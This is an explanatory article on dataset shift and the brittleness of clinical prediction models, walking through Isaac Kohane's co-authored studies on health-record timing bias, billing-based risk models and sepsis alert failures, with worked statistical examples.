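# Isaac Kohane on dataset shift and the brittleness of clinical AI models

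## What is dataset shift, and how does Kohane come to write about it?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to build a statistical model and the data the model receives in use. The problem arises wherever people use machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. In medicine the examples are usually patients' records, and hospitals use the resulting models to estimate, for instance, which patients are developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or will probably return within a month of going home. The rule stays the same until somebody revises it, but a hospital's patients and practices keep changing.

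Isaac Kohane, a physician and computer scientist, has written about this problem with several groups of colleagues. He is the first chair of the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School, and still held the post when Boles (2026) interviewed him in October for *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans*. He also edits *NEJM AI*, a sister journal of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). In another interview, about Digital Health's *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (2026), Kohane recalls that when he started medical school, he found medicine more of an art than the science he had expected, and turned to a doctorate in clinical AI under Peter Szolovits at MIT. Szolovits told him to finish his clinical training anyway, because physicians would take him more seriously, and he became a paediatric endocrinologist, a specialist in children's hormonal disorders.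 When the NEJM's leadership first asked him to start an AI journal, around 2019, he refused because he thought the research of the time would interest AI researchers more than practising doctors.

Much of Kohane's research reuses electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files of tests, diagnoses, treatments and notes that hospitals keep for care and billing. Harvard's profile *Isaac Kohane* credits him with several projects to "instrument" the healthcare enterprise for discovery, with whole health systems as "living laboratories". Anyone who uses hospital records for research has to ask what they measure, and the four papers relevant here arose from that question.

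- Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, a study in the BMJ, found that the timing of a laboratory test often predicts a patient's survival better than the result does.
- In *npj Digital Medicine*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, reported that models which received little beyond the traces of clinicians' actions came close to models which received the full record.
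- That July, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the NEJM, set out how clinicians and hospitals can recognise dataset shift and what they can do about it.
- Li, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *One Patient, Many Contexts*, extended the argument to language models and other general-purpose medical systems, whose answers can fit the record and still be wrong for the patient.

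Kohane's role in these papers varies. He and Griffin Weber designed the BMJ study, and Weber ran the analysis with Denis Agniel. Kohane is the last of seven authors on the *npj* paper, a position medical journals usually give to the senior researcher. The NEJM letter has eight authors, with Samuel Finlayson and Adarsh Subbaswamy as equal leads. Kohane is eighth of nine authors on the 2025 paper.

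### How a clinical model learns, and how people score it

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate each patient's risk of dying during the stay. Developers gather the records of past patients. For each one they have a set of inputs *x*, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and an outcome *y*, which is whether the patient died. Training is a search through a family of possible formulas *f* for the one whose predictions *f(x)* lie closest to the recorded outcomes. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, write the quantity that the search minimises as an average over the *n* patients in the file:

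R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here *L*, the loss, measures how far off a single prediction is, for example by the squared difference (y − f(x))². The hospital wants a small error on future patients, but nobody can compute that yet, so the average loss over past patients is used instead. This substitution is sound only if future patients come from the same population as past ones, and a difference between the two populations is called dataset shift.

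The usual test of a new model does not detect dataset shift. Developers hold back a random sample of patients, train the model on the rest and measure its error on those they held back. This guards against overfitting, where a model matches the quirks of its training examples and fails on other patients. But a random split draws both groups from the same population, so a good score is no evidence that the model will work at another hospital, or at the same hospital next year. Testing on a second dataset from elsewhere is only a partial check. Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, every study will lack them in the same way.

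Two measures of performance are common in this literature. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome.

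A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong risks. If all the risks from a well-calibrated model were halved, the order of the patients and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient whose true risk is 40% would be given a risk of 20%. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022) point out in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that the AUC depends only on ranks, so it need not carry any information about calibration. The order may be enough for a nurse deciding whom to visit first, but a doctor weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of the drug that prevents it needs an accurate number.

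### Three ways for the data to change

Statisticians define dataset shift through the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of inputs and outcome. There is a shift when

P_dev(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

where the left side describes the development data and the right side the patients on whom the hospital uses the model. The difference has to be systematic. Wan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 simulated patients and tested them on 1,000 further samples from the same source, and the error still varied from sample to sample by chance alone. One disappointing result at a new hospital, particularly a small one, therefore does not prove that anything has shifted.

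The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and dataset shifts are usually classified by which factor has changed.

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x). The standard example is a model built on adults and then tried on children. In the textbook version, P(y | x) stays the same, so patients with the same inputs run the same risk in both settings, and the new setting just has more patients of a kind that used to be rare. Wan and colleagues drop that condition as unrealistic, and the example of children supports them. A resting heart rate of 120 is worrying in an adult but ordinary in a toddler, so unless age is among the inputs, the meaning of the heart rate changes along with the patients. Wan and colleagues take their own example from sleep research. Even when people from the general population matched a sleep clinic's patients on every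 measured characteristic, prediction did not work equally well in the two groups, because nobody had measured everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to a sleep clinic.

Prior probability shift is a change in the frequency of the outcome, P(y). Wan and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Researchers developed the model on patients whom another doctor had referred to secondary care. In primary care, where fewer of the patients with suspicious symptoms have a clot, the model had lower sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and lower specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). The example is not purely prior probability shift, because sensitivity is measured only among the sick and specificity only among the healthy, so a change in the proportions of the two groups cannot by itself change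 either figure. The patients within each group must also have differed between the two settings.

Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(y | x), may change, so that the same findings carry a different risk, which is called concept shift. For example, vaccination and new variants changed how ill a Covid-19 patient with given findings would become, which affects a model that predicts the course of the disease from symptoms and scans at admission. Concept shift is the hardest of the three changes to deal with. The inputs may look the same as before, so a hospital that monitors only the inputs gets no warning. Wan and colleagues conclude that the relation has to be relearned from patients in the new setting whose outcomes are known.

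### The same alarm in two populations

A change in how common a disease is can make a model much less useful, even if nothing else changes. For example, two hospitals might each use a model that raises alarms with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, where the disease looks the same in both hospitals but is rarer in one.

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
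| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Alarms that are right | 47% (80 of 170) | 14% (16 of 114) |
| Patients classified correctly | 89% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The model is identical in the two columns. Nearly half of its alarms are right in the first hospital, but only about one in seven are right in the second. The AUC (for a yes-or-no alarm, the average of sensitivity and specificity) is the same in both, and the share of patients classified correctly is slightly higher in the second hospital because it has more healthy people whom the model correctly doesn't flag. Someone who looked only at those two rows would conclude that the model worked equally well in both hospitals. But its calibration is worse in the second. If the software attaches a 47% risk to every alarm, which was accurate in the first hospital, it overstates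 the risk in the second more than threefold.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, corrects this without any retraining. An alarm is eight times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one (80% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by eight. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, or 47%, and odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, or 14%. The second hospital needs to know only how common the disease is among its own patients. Dockès and colleagues say that a few examples are often enough to estimate this precisely, whereas Wan and colleagues say that an accurate estimate is hard to obtain in practice. Wan's view seems more accurate for a rare disease, because at a frequency of 2% a hospital has to determine whether each of a thousand patients has the disease to find about twenty cases. The correction makes the stated risk accurate, but about six in seven alarms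 at the second hospital are still false.

### Two definitions, and a separate idea

Finlayson and colleagues define dataset shift more narrowly than statisticians do. In their letter, it "occurs when a machine-learning system underperforms because of a mismatch" between the data used to develop the system and the data it is used on. The statistical definition covers any systematic mismatch, including those that do no harm. If a flexible model has captured the true relation over the whole range of patients, a change in the mix of patients won't necessarily reduce its accuracy. A change in prevalence may also have little effect if sick and healthy patients are easy to tell apart.

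Kohane has co-authored work using both definitions. In the *npj* paper, published less than four months before the letter, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues define dataset shift as a difference between the records that trained a model and the live data on which clinicians later use it, whether or not the model gets worse. The letter's narrower definition suits practising doctors, who have little reason to care about a mismatch that harms nobody. But it makes whether a shift has occurred depend on how performance is measured. In the alarm example, a hospital committee that tracked the AUC would report no dataset shift in the letter's sense, while the nurses who answered the alarms would say that the model had plainly got worse. The statistical definition separates what changed from whether the change did any damage, and a hospital has to find out both.

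Brittleness is a model's tendency to lose accuracy sharply after a change that a competent clinician would adjust to. It is a property of the model, so the same shift in the data can make one model far less accurate and barely affect another. Dockès and colleagues give a simulated example in which two models learned to separate patients from healthy people and were then applied to an older population. Although both had learned from the same people, the model that could draw a curved boundary between the groups did well, while the one that could draw only a straight line did poorly. This result goes against a common intuition that simpler models are safer.

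The comparison with a clinician matters because some changes would defeat any doctor too, and it would be odd to call a model brittle for failing on those. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate dataset shift with a change that a doctor could account for. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert that was raising spurious alarms during the Covid-19 pandemic. A doctor on the ward that month had Covid-19 as an obvious second explanation for a fever, but the model could not take it into account.

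Li and colleagues use "brittle" to describe newer systems that combine images, laboratory values and written notes but fail when one of these is missing. For example, they say such a system should be able to classify a tumour without microscope slides. A doctor in that case would turn to the laboratory values and notes.

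## How much of a medical record reflects the care rather than the illness?

A laboratory result enters a patient's record only if somebody orders the test. The record therefore shows both what the laboratory found and that a doctor thought the test worth doing, along with the hour of the test and the time since the last one. Agniel and colleagues call the laboratory's finding "patient pathophysiology" and the circumstances of the order "healthcare process". They asked which better predicts patient survival. The answer matters for dataset shift because a model that relies on the circumstances of the order depends on the habits of particular doctors, which can change while the disease stays the same.

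### The Boston study

The data came from 669,452 patients who visited Brigham and Women's Hospital or Massachusetts General Hospital in the year starting in July 2005. Agniel and colleagues studied the 272 kinds of laboratory test that had numeric results and that doctors had ordered for at least 1,000 of these patients that year, excluding HIV tests for privacy. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one order at random from the year, then looked for the patient's previous order of the same test, as far back as 2001. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive in July 2009. The records gave no dates of death, so follow-up ranged from three years to nearly four.

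For each kind of test they then fitted several models that differed only in their inputs. Every model included the patient's age, sex and race. One added the test result and the laboratory's flag for a high or low value. Another added the hour and the day of the week of the order and, where the patient had an earlier test of the same kind, the number of hours between the two. A combined model had all of these. The models share one form:

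log(p / (1 − p)) = a + (age, sex, race) + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Here *p* is the probability of survival, *a* is a constant, and each *g* is the separate effect of one input. That effect may be a curve, since a straight line couldn't represent the fact that very low and very high white blood cell counts are both bad signs.

### White blood cell counts

Agniel and colleagues use the white blood cell count as an example. Infection, inflammation or leukaemia can raise it, and bone marrow failure or cancer treatment can lower it. As expected, patients with a normal count survived more often (94.3%) than those with a low count (86.7%) or a high one (87.9%).

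Patients with a normal count at 4 am survived less often (85.4%) than patients with a low or high count at 4 pm (93.0% and 91.4%). Agniel and colleagues' explanation is that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so ordering the test then is a bad sign, whatever the result. The same goes for weekends. Patients with a normal count on a Sunday survived about as often (87.8%) as patients with a low or high count on a Wednesday (87.4% and 88.8%).

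The time between tests made the largest difference. Patients who had a normal count less than a day after another count had a survival rate of 78.9%. When at least a year had passed since the last count, the rate was 97.4% for patients with a low count and 95.3% for those with a high one. Doctors rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless they are worried about the patient.

Worry is only part of the explanation. Early-morning tests are much more common among inpatients, and many hospitals draw routine blood from everyone on a ward before the doctors' morning round. A 4 am test may therefore mean only that the patient was already in the hospital. Agniel and colleagues found that separating inpatients from other patients explained some, but not all, of the association between the hour of the test and survival. The hour itself has no effect on the patient's health.

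### The two headline results

The first of the study's two main results concerns whether a doctor ordered a test at all. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), the presence of an order alone had a statistically significant association with survival, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests were among the worst signs. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were less likely to die. With so many patients, even a small association can be statistically significant, so significance reveals little about the size of an association.

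Agniel and colleagues also compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. They could build models with two consecutive tests for 210 of the 272 kinds of test. Timing predicted survival better for 118 of them, the result did better for 56, and for the remaining 36 neither improved on age, sex and race. The published figure of 68% is 118 out of 174, which leaves out the 36. As a share of all 210, it is 56%, so "most tests" is a fairer summary than "more than two-thirds". For 127 of the 210, the best model used both timing and results, so the results usually improved the prediction.

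Much of timing's advantage over test results comes from the gap between tests. The gap was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, compared with 56 for the result and 47 for the hour. Agniel and colleagues also fitted models for 248 tests using only one order per patient, which leaves no gap to measure. In those models, the value or its flag was the best single predictor for 51% of tests, and the hour or weekday for 48%. A single time stamp was thus about as informative as a single result, and timing pulled ahead only when the models also included how soon the doctor ordered the test again.

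As a check, they repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome. A test's timing predicted readmission better than its result did for 56 of the 107 tests they modelled (52%), or 80% of the 70 tests where either helped.

The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) misreports the 86% figure. It states that timing was more important than the value "in up to 86% of lab tests", but the 86% refers to the presence of an order. The figure for timing is 68% of the tests where either kind of information helped, or 56% of those modelled. The mistake is odd because Kohane co-wrote both papers. The supplement uses the number to warn that new ordering habits could disrupt a model, and that warning is just as reasonable with the correct figure.

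### Limits of the study, and a use for the signal

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple. They left out diagnoses, drugs, smoking and family history, which a serious attempt to predict survival would include. The hour of a blood test might add little to a model that already included a diagnosis of leukaemia. The study therefore shows how well timing predicts survival compared with a lone test result, but not how much timing would add to a full record.

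They also pooled the two hospitals, although they say that a more complete analysis would separate them. The records were already more than a decade old when the paper came out. Some blood values rise and fall over the day in healthy people too, so part of what looks like a doctor's decision may be biology. The timing of a test also doesn't show why it was ordered. A test could be repeated after six hours because a doctor was alarmed, because a standing protocol required it or because the first sample was spoiled.

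Agniel and colleagues also conclude that the irregular timing of tests is useful information, because doctors order tests for reasons. Analysts often treat it as noise and remove it. A 4 am order reflects the doctor's examination, experience and intuition, which the record seldom states elsewhere. The team suggests that researchers who have only insurance claims, which lack test results, could estimate which results were abnormal by looking for tests that were soon repeated. They ask analysts to include such signals openly and to update the models as practice changes.

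This is good advice for a researcher who wants to know how sick a group of patients was. It is much less useful for advising the doctor who ordered the test, because that doctor already knows why they ordered it.

### Predictions from billing records

Kohane took up this problem three years later with Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues. They separated data that record clinicians' decisions, such as a prescription or an order for a non-routine test, from data that measure the patient, such as the result of that test. They asked how well a model could predict from almost nothing except the decisions.

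The study used billing data on 42.9 million admissions of more than one day, at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. One set of models received only demographic details, such as age, sex and type of insurance. A second also received information from admission, such as whether it was an emergency and the specialty of the admitting doctor. A third received all of this plus every charge up to midnight on the first day. A list of charges shows that the laboratory measured troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but not the result. Even so, the paper's sample bill for one patient lists two troponin tests, an electrocardiogram, aspirin and the blood thinner heparin, and most doctors would guess a heart attack from that alone.

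Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues compared the results with those of models that Rajkomar and colleagues published in 2018. Those models used full records, including notes, vital signs and test results. The last column below converts each AUC into the share of patient pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

| Outcome | AUC, first-day charges | AUC, full records | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
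| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 11% against 5% |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 | 18% against 14% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 29% against 23% |

According to *Behind the paper*, a plain-language account of the study, the charge models had about 120 pieces of information per patient and the full-record models had about 217,000. Given that difference, the scores are strikingly close, though less so for deaths, where the charge model made about twice as many ranking errors.

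The comparison is also rough because the two groups studied different patients. Some of the differences put the charge models at a disadvantage. If a patient arrived at 11:30 pm, the charge models had half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours. Rajkomar's group had also tuned its full-record models to two particular hospitals. But the charge models had an advantage too, because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues had about 200 times as many cases.

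They infer that models with full records may also get much of their accuracy from clinicians' suspicions, which they call looking over the clinician's shoulder. When a doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a troponin test, the order raises the model's estimate of risk, so the estimate reflects what the doctor already suspected. The estimate could even mislead the doctor. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still gives a high risk because of the order. The doctor might then order more tests to find out what the model has detected, and those orders could themselves cause dataset shift.

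Similar accuracy does not prove that two models work in the same way. Doctors order tests in response to the patient's condition, so orders and measurements overlap heavily, and a model could reach a high score from vital signs and blood results alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did not examine which inputs the full-record models relied on, and they could not tell which charges came from a doctor's judgment and which from routine. In their abstract they write only that models with similar performance "may" draw on clinicians' behaviour, but in the discussion they state that current models extrapolate from the clinician's thinking, which is more than this comparison can show. Their charge-based model does provide a baseline that other models should beat before anyone claims they give doctors new information.

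### A sepsis model scored before clinicians act

A more direct test is to evaluate a model in daily use only on the predictions it made before clinicians began to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this with the first sepsis model from Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use. The model scored each patient every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. The data covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, and patients developed sepsis in 3,766 of them.

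Kamran and colleagues took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with progressively earlier cut-offs. The earliest was the time of the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen). They treated any of these orders as a sign that somebody already suspected sepsis.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Alarms that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
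|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Researchers usually score such a model on its predictions up to the moment when the patient meets the formal criteria, but in 85% of sepsis cases a clinician had placed one of the four orders by then. The AUC was 0.61 for predictions made before an order for fluids and 0.53 for those made before an order for a blood culture, which doctors tend to request when they strongly suspect an infection. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that the team suspects some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

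Suspicion, however, does not account for the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47. An earlier prediction is harder anyway, because the record contains less. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of the fall may have nothing to do with orders. The method may also have put both models at a disadvantage, because a patient's highest score tends to rise the longer the stay lasts, and patients with sepsis often had only a few hours before somebody ordered a test. This could explain why Epic's model was slightly worse than chance.

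*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an earlier cut-off changes which patients and predictions enter the comparison, so the size of the drop does not measure the clinicians' contribution. The cut-off also doesn't fully exclude clinicians' judgment, since a worried nurse may check a patient more often before anyone orders a test. Whatever the reason for the drop, the model at Michigan gave clinicians no useful warning before they had started to act.

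Yang and colleagues also explain why ordinary checks miss the problem. Developers routinely look for data leakage, where a model receives information from after the moment of prediction, such as a discharge code. A lactate order that is already in the record when the model runs passes this check. But it is unavailable before anyone has thought of sepsis, when a warning would be most valuable.

### Newer models

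Epic released a second version of the model in 2022 that depends much less on clinicians having acted. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Vaidya reported a statement from an Epic spokesperson complaining that a critical meta-analysis drew largely on studies of the first-generation models. That is a fair point about the current product, but Wong and colleagues note that more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

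Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed does not count as a case. The study can show that the model was ahead of clinicians who eventually acted, but not whether it would catch the patients they missed. The model also depends on clinicians' orders, because its scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

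Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the same version at Mass General Brigham, which includes both hospitals from the 2018 study. They ran it on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the scores, so alerts could not have influenced the orders. Under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, its AUC was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics. It dropped to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues write that they found no significant degradation, which is hard to reconcile with that drop. In the lactate analysis, a measure of precision that rises when the outcome is more common went up from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the restriction left a group with more sepsis, and those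 patients may have been harder for the model to tell apart.

Outside Epic's products, the evidence is thinner. Huang (2025), in *MIMIC-Sepsis*, used the records of 35,239 intensive care patients to predict early death, length of stay and the onset of shock. Adding treatments such as fluids, antibiotics and ventilation improved the predictions substantially, particularly for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Treatment affects whether a patient dies, so including it in a model may be reasonable. Still, the gain for transformers means a more modern design won't by itself stop a model from depending on clinicians' decisions.

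The same question applies to generative models trained on health records, which produce many possible futures for a patient and count how often an event such as a readmission appears. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah call for "shortcut audits" to check whether such forecasts rest on administrative codes instead of medical conditions. They do not report how any model would do on such an audit.

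Even a missing test result can be informative to an AI agent that orders tests itself. If an agent practises on a real patient's record and asks for a scan the patient never had, it can infer from the blank that the treating doctor saw no need for one. *ClinVerse* (2026), a simulated hospital for training and testing such agents, addresses this by using a separate model to generate a plausible result for any test missing from the record. The agent can then no longer learn from what the doctor left out, but part of its evidence about the patient is invented.

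## What changes make a clinical model fail?

A model that relies on doctors' habits can fail when those habits change. Hospitals also replace their software, merge with other hospitals and adopt new treatments, and each of these can alter the data a model receives. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Kohane and his seven co-authors sort such changes into three groups: technology, population and setting, and behaviour. These groups describe changes in the hospital, and a single change can produce several of the statistical types of dataset shift, which describe how the data changed.

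The publication is a short letter with a checklist, not a new study. The checklist has 14 questions, such as whether the hospital has new scanners or new financial incentives. Each question comes with one or two examples, mostly from earlier research, with details in a supplement. The examples show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often.

The authors come from medicine, computer science and law. Kohane and Samuel Finlayson were at Harvard Medical School, Karandeep Singh was at the University of Michigan's medical school, and Adarsh Subbaswamy, a computer scientist, was at Johns Hopkins. John Bowers, Annabel Kupke and Jonathan Zittrain were at law schools. Suchi Saria, also a computer scientist, listed Bayesian Health as her affiliation. It sells clinical AI software, so she had a commercial interest in the subject.

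### New software and new machines

In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) used records of 21,877 stays in a Boston intensive care unit to predict, from a patient's first 24 hours, whether the patient would die in the unit. In 2008 the hospital had replaced its record software, CareVue, with MetaVision, which used different codes for the same measurements. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. Because the new records had no item 211, a model trained on the older records processed new patients as if their heart rate had never been measured.

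In the worst case, the model's AUC for predicting death fell by 0.29. Nestor and colleagues then used clinical knowledge to group the 181 raw measurements into 68 concepts, so that both heart rate codes fed the same input. This reduced the drop to 0.06. Retraining was much less effective. Most models did not recover quickly, even when they were retrained every year on all earlier records.

The switch wasn't subtle, although Finlayson and colleagues write in their supplement that it "subtly" altered how the software recorded measurements. Anyone who knew about it could have matched the codes in advance. Researchers had missed the problem because the public version of these records hides the real dates to protect patients. They had trained and tested their models on a random mix of years, so the training data included both sets of codes. Nestor and colleagues needed special permission to learn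 the year of each stay. They simulated the failure using only past records, so no patient's care depended on the models.

Other technical changes are harder to spot. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that received only X-ray images but had learned to recognise which scanner took them. When researchers tested it on patients matched for scanner and similar details, it did significantly worse. If a hospital X-rays most of its injured patients on one machine, signs of that machine in the image help the model predict a fracture, but they stop helping when the hospital replaces the machine.

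### A different hospital

In *Assessment of a Deep Learning Model Based on Electronic Health Record Data*, Norgeot, Glicksberg and colleagues (2019) built a model to predict whether a patient's rheumatoid arthritis would be under control at the next visit. Its AUC was 0.91 at the San Francisco university clinic where they developed it, but 0.74 at a nearby safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. The test groups had only 116 and 117 patients, so the true drop could be much smaller or larger than 0.17.

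The two clinics differed in too many ways to tell which difference caused the drop. At the university clinic, 51% of patients were white and 63% had received biologics, a more advanced class of drug. At the safety-net hospital, the figures were 12% and 29%. The clinics also used different record software. Visit frequency may also have mattered, because the typical gap between visits was 100 days at the university clinic and 180 days at the safety-net hospital. The model divided each patient's history into 120-day blocks, so many blocks at the safety-net hospital probably contained no new measure of the disease.

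Finlayson and colleagues list this result as a failure, but Norgeot and colleagues considered it promising. A model they trained on 125 of the safety-net hospital's own patients had an AUC of only 0.62. A small clinic may therefore do better with a model trained elsewhere, even if it is less accurate at the clinic than where it was trained, than with a model trained on the clinic's own patients.

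CC-Cruiser, a Chinese system for diagnosing cataracts in children, is a better example of brittleness. According to Finlayson and colleagues, its accuracy was over 98% in a pilot study but under 89% in a trial at several hospitals. *Improving the Generalizability of Infantile Cataracts Detection* gives a likely reason: all 886 images used to train the system came from one eye centre. In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 350 children to the system or to senior eye doctors. The system's diagnoses were right 87.4% of the time and the doctors' 99.1%, so diagnosis was not unusually hard at the new clinics.

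A model doesn't always perform worse in a new setting. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's sepsis model at four sites in a community health system. Its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96 at every site.

### Billing codes and blood draws

Changes in behaviour can alter the outcome a model predicts as well as its inputs. In the 2000s the American agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, introduced new billing codes for sepsis and new payment groups based on severity. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study which found that, effectively overnight, recorded cases of non-severe sepsis doubled, severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, and sepsis on admission rose 3.8-fold. The recorded death rate among these patients fell.

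Hospitals were probably recording sepsis in milder cases than before, since the disease can't have spread that fast. This would also explain the lower death rate. A model trained on the old codes would seem to miss many cases, although neither the model nor the patients had changed.

The definition of sepsis still strongly affects how well a model appears to work. Dutta and colleagues applied three widely used definitions to the same hospital visits. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC of Epic's current model from 0.85 to 0.94.

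Finlayson and colleagues also warn that if a ward starts ordering a test routinely, the orders may inflate patients' risk scores. The hour of a test can inflate them too. In the Boston study of laboratory tests, a blood count at 4 am was a bad sign even when the result was normal.

Suppose a hospital ward has 1,000 patients. Doctors are worried about 100 of them and order their blood tests for 4 am, and 20 of these patients die. The other 900 have their tests during the day, and 18 of them die. A model given only the hour of the test learns to predict a 20% risk of death for anyone tested at 4 am and 2% for everyone else.

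The ward then moves routine blood draws for stable patients to 4 am, so that the results are ready for the morning round. If this affects 400 of the next 1,000 patients, and patients are as ill as before, the model's predictions change as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 4 am test | 100 | 500 |
| Deaths the model predicts among them | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths that occur among them | 20 | 28 |
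| Their actual risk | 20% | 5.6% |
| AUC for all 1,000 patients | 0.72 | 0.62 |

The model now overestimates the risk of each of the 400 stable patients tenfold, which is an example of concept shift. A real model would have other inputs, such as blood pressure, which would reduce the error but probably not remove it. A doctor who knew about the new schedule would stop treating a 4 am test as a warning. Someone monitoring the model's inputs would notice five times as many early tests, but couldn't tell from that whether the patients were sicker or the schedule had changed.

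### The Michigan shutdown

The letter's main example raises the same difficulty. The University of Michigan's hospital used Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, and alerted staff at a score of 6. The hospital turned the alerts off in April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. Singh, who headed the committee responsible, said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable".

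Singh and others later checked whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted at most one alert per patient per day at hospitals in four health systems. They aligned the counts by the week of each hospital's first Covid-19 case.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
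|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient.

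The weekly figures suggest that the share of patients with an alert rose in the first two weeks mainly because the hospitals were emptying. They had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who would have come in for these were less likely to set off an alert. The cancellations could raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the number of alerts. Between the second week and the fifth, the number of patients barely changed and alerts rose by 44%, which suggests that either the hospitals were admitting patients with higher scores or the patients already there were getting worse.

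Finlayson and colleagues attribute the alerts at Michigan to two effects of the pandemic. It changed patients' demographic characteristics, which is covariate shift. It also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift, because a fever could now be due to Covid-19. Their letter presents the two together, but its description of the alerts as "spurious" depends on the concept shift. Under pure covariate shift, patients with the same findings run the same risk as before, so a hospital full of sicker patients ought to have more alerts.

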